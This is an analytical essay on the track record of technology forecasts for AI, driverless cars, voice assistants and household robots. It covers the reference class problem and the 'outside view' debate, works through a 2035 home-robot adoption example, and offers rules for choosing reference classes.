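Erdil's evidence is forecasts by people who assumed that future AI would be a better version of present AI. In 2013 the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne expected computers to automate jobs whose every step a programmer could specify. A few years later, a popular book described AI as a technology for making predictions cheaper. In 2016 Andrew Ng, who had made the forecast about voice search, published a table of what AI could do. The table omitted answering questions, programming and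 mathematics, the abilities that stood out by 2025. Erdil thinks the economist Daron Acemoglu repeated the mistake in 2024 by estimating that AI would add only 0.7 percent to economic output over ten years. That estimate might be right for cheaper and better chatbots, but not for systems with new abilities.

Erdil started from the human brain, which shows that a learning method can work with only about 10^24 operations of training. AI companies had that much computing power by 2025 but had not found the method. He assumed that finding it would take at most 10^45 operations, an upper limit on what evolution could have used, and that companies had already used up to about 10^30. If each of the 15 powers of ten in between is equally likely to be enough, a thousandfold increase by 2030 would cover three of them, giving a 20 percent chance of finding the method. He halved this to allow for errors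 in the model, then added that the true chance was probably well above 10 percent.

The AI Futures Project has come closest to a reply. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead still considered METR's trend the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI will automate coding (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). Erdil could agree, since AI can already write code. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the method had "huge weaknesses", because nobody knows what time horizon an AI would need to count as a fully automated programmer, or whether any time horizon would be enough. They therefore added trends in revenue and in how much AI speeds up programmers.

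Erdil's own method is much harder to test, because nobody can hindcast the arrival of human-level AI and the 20 percent figure depends on giving every power of ten the same odds. His best-known example of such reasoning is Kurzweil, whose forecast of human-level AI in 2029 is not yet due and whose forecast for the price of brain-scale computing was far too optimistic. Erdil also used the method to predict that AI would master scientific reasoning sooner than perception and movement, because evolution has had far longer to perfect the latter in people. The mathematical results of 2026 and the robots' trouble with dishes support that prediction.

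His objection applied fully to household robots in early 2025, when he saw no good tests with scores to extrapolate. Playground now has a series of such scores, but it projected a three-month trend twelve months ahead. If Farmer and Lafond's formula held for robot scores, four-fifths of the expected squared error in that forecast would come from not knowing the true rate of progress.

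## Comparing the cases and choosing a reference class

The table lists the most informative claims from each of the seven cases. "None" means the case had no claim of that kind to score.

| Case | Gadget | Claim | Deadline | Capability | Product | Adoption | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home robots, 1983 | Home computer | Robots will spread as computers did | 1983 to 1990 | Late (tour guides) | True (a $1,000 robot) | Late (household programs) | Too early |
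| Kurzweil, 1999 | Home computer | Cheap computing will transform daily life | 2019 | Late (spoken conversation) | False (a $1,000 computer to match the brain) | False (household robots everywhere) | Too early |
| Gates, 2007 | PC | Robots will follow the PC into the home | 2008 to 2025 | True (speech), false (moving patients) | None | False (a robot in every Korean home) | Too early |
| Voice, from 2014 | Phones and smart speakers | Speech will replace much typing | 2019 to 2022 | None | None | False (half of all searches) | Too early |
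| Driverless cars, from 2015 | Driver assistance | Software will make cars driverless | 2017 to 2020 | Late (coast-to-coast drive) | False (a car to sleep in) | False (a million robotaxis) | Too early |
| Sceptics, from 2017 | Gadgets and programs that disappointed | Progress will be slow | End of 2025, or none given | True (no robot that can get around almost any home) | False (GPT-3 in no serious product) | None | Too late on language |
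| Humanoids, from 2021 | Chatbots and electric cars | Humanoids will soon do useful work | 2022 to 2027 | True (a prototype) | Not yet due (sale to the public) | False at the deadline (thousands of working robots) | Too early |

In six of the seven cases, every error in the table was a date that was too early. Only the sceptics predicted dates that were too late, and they did so only for language.

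The forecasters did worst on adoption. Across the seven cases, 18 adoption claims were definite enough to score and had passed their deadlines. None was fully true, one was partly true, three were late and 14 were false. Of 13 capability claims, five were true, three partly true, three late and two false. The bias towards famous failures applied to both kinds of claim, so it doesn't easily explain the gap between them. Brooks's forecasts explain some of the gap, since two of the five true capability claims were his predictions that something would not happen yet.

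The cases differ in their bottleneck, the hardest thing that has to work before the forecast can come true. Handling objects has been the bottleneck for household robots since 1983. For driverless cars, it was avoiding rare failures. Voice assistants first had to understand requests that no engineer had prepared for, and when language models solved that, most people still preferred to type. Display glasses were on sale by 2019, but few people wanted to wear them.

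In most of the cases, the gadget had succeeded without facing the bottleneck. A home computer doesn't have to pick anything up, and driver assistance leaves the rare failures to the driver. The gadget's success was therefore weak evidence about the part of the problem that mattered most.

### Where pundits, experts and trends can be compared

Pundits, experts and trend forecasts have seldom covered the same question over the same period, so nobody can rank them overall, though a few comparisons are reasonably fair.

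Kurzweil extended his curve for the speed of computers in 1999, and around 2004 the clock speeds of chips stopped rising at their old rate. A researcher working for Muehlhauser later looked into what the chip industry had expected, and reported the findings in the comments on Muehlhauser's forum post *Model Combination and Adjustment*. In its roadmaps, the industry had identified the main cause, current leaking through ever smaller transistors, and had warned that progress might stall between 2003 and 2005. But the researcher found nobody who had predicted that it would. The editions from 2001 to 2005 still listed future clock speeds that were far too high, though the industry called them targets. The specialists understood the danger better than Kurzweil did, but anyone who relied on their published numbers would also have been too optimistic.

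Ng and at least one of Pew's experts made the same mistake about voice in the same year. Musk and the World Economic Forum's panel were both badly wrong about driverless cars, but their forecasts are less comparable because Musk was looking less than two years ahead and the panel nearly twelve.

Experts and trends can be compared on time horizons. In spring 2026 LEAP's experts expected the 80 percent horizon to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of the year. Extending the old seven-month doubling time by eight months gives 1.5 × 2^(8/7), or 3.3 hours, so the experts' answer was almost the same as the slower trend's. A four-month doubling time gives six hours. Since a model had nearly reached the experts' figure by May, the faster trend was probably the better guide. (Both doubling times come from horizons at 50 percent reliability, so the match is only approximate.)

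There is no fair comparison of forecasts about household robots. Pundits forecast how many homes would have a robot, machine-learning researchers forecast when a machine could fold laundry, and before 2025 there was no good series of test scores to extrapolate from.

### Why one case gives many answers

To use past cases, a forecaster has to decide which ones count as similar. Suppose someone wants to know the chance that a 40-year-old rock climber who has never smoked will live to 80. The climber belongs to three groups with different survival rates: 40-year-olds, climbers and people who have never smoked. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. They usually treat it as a problem for those who define probability as frequency, but Alan Hájek argues that it also affects other accounts of probability, at least those that give useful guidance. His answer is that every probability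 is relative to some condition, so the climber has no unconditional chance of reaching 80. Hájek concedes that this doesn't tell someone making a decision which condition to use.

Researchers who study planning worry more about people who use no reference class. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) argued that decision makers tend to see each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. It called this the inside view, a forecast made from the plan itself. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman says that the expert on the Israeli curriculum team had been as optimistic as everyone else, and had not connected his guess with what he knew about other teams until someone asked. He also calls the accuracy of the expert's second, much longer estimate a fluke. He writes that a reference class gives only a rough idea of the answer, and only "if the reference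 class is properly chosen".

For building projects, a poor choice of reference class usually does limited harm. A railway tunnel could count as a rail project or as a tunnel. In Flyvbjerg's data, rail projects overran their cost forecasts by 44.7 percent on average, and bridges and tunnels by 33.8 percent. A $1 billion forecast for the tunnel would therefore rise to about $1.45 billion or $1.34 billion, depending on the class. Results within each class vary far more than the two averages differ, with standard deviations of 38 and 62 percentage points. Even so, *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) describes choosing the class as "both art and science", and collecting good data on it as the most time-consuming part of the method.

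### The argument over the outside view

With AI, the choice of reference class can determine the answer. In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky describes a dispute over whether AI might begin to improve itself and transform the world. One forum user grouped this idea with beliefs in a coming new world, all of which had supposedly proved false. The economist Robin Hanson compared it to earlier jumps in the rate of growth, such as farming and industry, and concluded that the next jump might make the economy double every week or two. Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose, he would compare it to the origin of life. He called the dispute "reference class tennis", because each side could choose a class that supported what it already believed and then claim the authority of the outside view.

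Yudkowsky accepts the experiments on students and their essays because the past cases resemble the new one as closely as they resemble each other. Where the resemblance is weaker, he thinks the forecaster is only making an analogy, and would do better to reason about causes and make weak, vague predictions. By this standard, none of the forecasts in the table took an outside view.

Hanson replied that he had never tried to end the discussion with a single class. He proposed that people openly compare their ways of classifying events, including how well each had worked for others. This is a good suggestion, but someone has to collect the record first. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, a 2005 mailing list exchange, one participant similarly proposed gathering past predictions of supposedly unprecedented events and counting how many came true and how long they took. Yudkowsky answered that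 if a class isn't immediately obvious, "you can't make one up" and call the result an outside view.

The seven cases are a small, biased version of the collection the participant wanted. A forecaster who used them would have learned to push back any date for household robots, which would have helped. But the same habit would have led them to expect little from language models in 2022.

Daniel Kokotajlo, later of the AI Futures Project, proposed that people stop using the term "outside view" and instead say which method they were using. The term once meant forecasting from a reference class, but he had heard people use it for extending a trend, deferring to experts and distrusting anything that sounded like science fiction. He didn't object to these methods in themselves, but complained that the experiments supported only reference-class forecasting, while the others gained credibility from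 sharing its name.

Muehlhauser had suggested a smaller change, saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view" as a reminder that there are others. That seems enough where the speaker also names the class. But neither change of wording helps a forecaster choose a class. If the choice is a matter of judgment, as Manheim writes in *Multitudinous outside views*, it can start to look like "inside-views all the way down".

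### American homes with a general-purpose robot in 2035

A numerical example shows how much the choice of reference class can matter. Suppose someone wants to forecast the share of American homes that will have a general-purpose robot in 2035, meaning one that does several different chores, including some that need hands, without a remote operator. The share today is close to zero. Suppose also that sales begin in 2026, which is a generous assumption because NEO still depends on operators.

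The first class is the personal computer, which first went on sale in kit form in 1975, so 2035 corresponds to 1984. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Households With a Computer and Internet Use* (2010) puts the share of households with a computer at 8.2 percent in 1984, 15 percent in 1989 and 36.6 percent in 1997. The share did not pass half until 2000. Even if robots spread as fast as computers did, half of American homes would not have one until about 2051.

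The second class is the robot vacuum. The Roomba went on sale in 2002, so 2035 corresponds to 2011. Good figures for that year are hard to find, but later ones give a rough upper limit. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 13 percent of adults had a robot vacuum in February 2026, and YouGov's *How Americans use and replace their vacuum cleaners* gives 15 percent. A straight line from zero in 2002 to Pew's 13 percent passes through 5 percent in 2011. Sales usually start slowly, so the real share was probably lower, perhaps 2 or 3 percent.

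Parks Associates' *A Home Robot Could Be Amazon's Next Gamble* gives this some support. It found robot vacuums in 5 to 6 percent of homes with broadband, when smart speakers were already common. But it also reports that 11 to 12 percent of these homes had both a robot vacuum and a smart speaker, which is impossible if the first figure covers all robot vacuums. The report therefore deserves little weight.

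The third class is the home robots of the 1980s. If all 22,000 or so had gone to American homes, 0.025 percent of the country's 87 million households would have had one.

| Reference class | Share of US homes in 2035 | Number of homes, out of 130 million |
|---|---|---|
| Personal computers | 8.2% | 11 million |
| Robot vacuums | 2 to 5% | 2.6 to 6.5 million |
| Home robots of the 1980s | 0.025% | 33,000 |

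The highest forecast is more than 300 times the lowest. The forecasts also depend on the starting date. Most households with a computer in 1984 had acquired it within the previous two years, so only about 2.5 percent of households had one at the end of 1982. If the first useful robot goes on sale in 2028 instead of 2026, the forecast from computers falls from 8.2 to 2.5 percent.

A forecaster can justify giving a class more weight by showing that its products had the same bottleneck as the new one. Handling ordinary objects is still a bottleneck for today's humanoids, as it was for the robots of the 1980s, so the third class deserves a good deal of weight. It would lose most of that weight if an independent test showed a robot doing several chores reliably in unfamiliar homes.

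In some ways, the robot vacuum would be a better guide to household robots than the computer, because it too has to work around furniture, pets and children. It also shows how slowly even a successful household robot can spread. Companies shipped 32.72 million cleaning robots in 2025, according to IDC's *Global Home Cleaning Robot Market 2025* (2026), yet most American homes still don't have one. But a vacuum does only one chore. A robot that also cooked and did the laundry might be worth much more to a household and, like a computer, it would do many jobs. For now, price weakens the comparison with computers, since renting NEO costs almost $6,000 a year.

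Suppose the forecaster gives the 1980s robots a weight of 60 percent, robot vacuums 30 percent and computers 10 percent, and uses a figure of 3.5 percent for the vacuums. The weighted average is then about 1.9 percent. That number is misleading on its own because it combines a 60 percent chance that hardly any homes have a robot with a 40 percent chance that millions do. Someone planning a factory would need to know both of those chances.

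All three classes could also give estimates that are too low. None of them includes a period when AI was doing a growing share of the engineering, as it is now. If AI soon speeds up robot design as much as it has sped up programming, the history of earlier products may be little help in predicting how quickly a capable robot arrives. It would still be some help in predicting how quickly people replace what they have at home.

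### Four rules and how they would have worked

*A reference class should share the technology's bottleneck, not just have a similar-looking market.* Gates was right that robotics resembled early computing, but the resemblance was between the industries. His article listed grasping among the unsolved problems, so he could have applied this rule at the time and compared his forecast with the robots of the 1980s. The rule would also have supported his forecast of a pocket-sized PC, which faced no such obstacle.

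*Model Combination and Adjustment* also recommends choosing cases with a similar causal structure. But the rule fails when somebody removes the bottleneck. Anyone who matched chatbots to earlier conversation programs would have expected more scripted replies. Erdil gives another example from 2012, when Hanson asked AI experts how far the field had come towards human-level ability in the previous 20 years. Extrapolating from their answers put human-level AI a century or more away. So a forecaster should also ask whether anyone is working on a method that would get around the bottleneck.

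It helps to forecast capability, product and adoption separately, because a forecast can be unlikely even when each step seems possible. Horvitz forecast only that a driverless car would cross the country without intervention by 2025, and he was right. Musk expected the technology to work and a million robotaxis to follow almost at once. Suppose, with invented odds, he had given a 50 percent chance that the software would work by 2020, 50 percent that regulators and insurers would then accept it, and 20 percent that owners would then offer their cars in such numbers. The chance of a million robotaxis would have been 5 percent. Separate forecasts would have helped less with Ng's forecast about searches, since much of the technology already worked and he was mainly wrong about what people would prefer.

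A forecaster should use several reference classes, including some failures. In 1983 McComb used three precedents, but all of them were successes. The price records of products that depended less on chips would have given him a wider range. If the price of the $1,495 RB5X had fallen as fast as that of transistors, it would have cost about $125 five years later. At the rate for black-and-white televisions it would have cost about $1,040, and at the rate for electric cookers about $1,350.

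This would have made McComb's price forecast more careful, but his adoption forecast would still have been wrong, because few people bought even the cheap robots. A list of failed products would have been more useful, because it would have made him consider what else could go wrong.

A commenter on Muehlhauser's post objected that anyone who combines several outside views is taking an inside view, since they choose which ones to include. Another suggested deciding how to choose reference classes before looking at the question. That would at least stop forecasters from dropping a class because they disliked the forecast it led to.

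*Forecasters can write down in advance what would show that their analogy is wrong.* If Musk had written that missing the 2017 date for his coast-to-coast demonstration would mean the remaining problems were harder than he thought, the miss would have given him a reason for doubt more than a year before he forecast a million robotaxis. The condition has to be specific. Even Brooks, who reviewed his predicted dates every year, was able to leave his prediction about driverless taxis open.

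In the 2035 example, if general-purpose robots are following the path of computers from a 2026 start, sales should be near 150,000 in 2028, 258,000 in 2029 and 4.9 million in 2034. Sales of 20,000 in 2029 would be a good reason to abandon the comparison with computers, and sales of 300,000 robots that could do chores without an operator would be an equally good reason to abandon the comparison with the 1980s.
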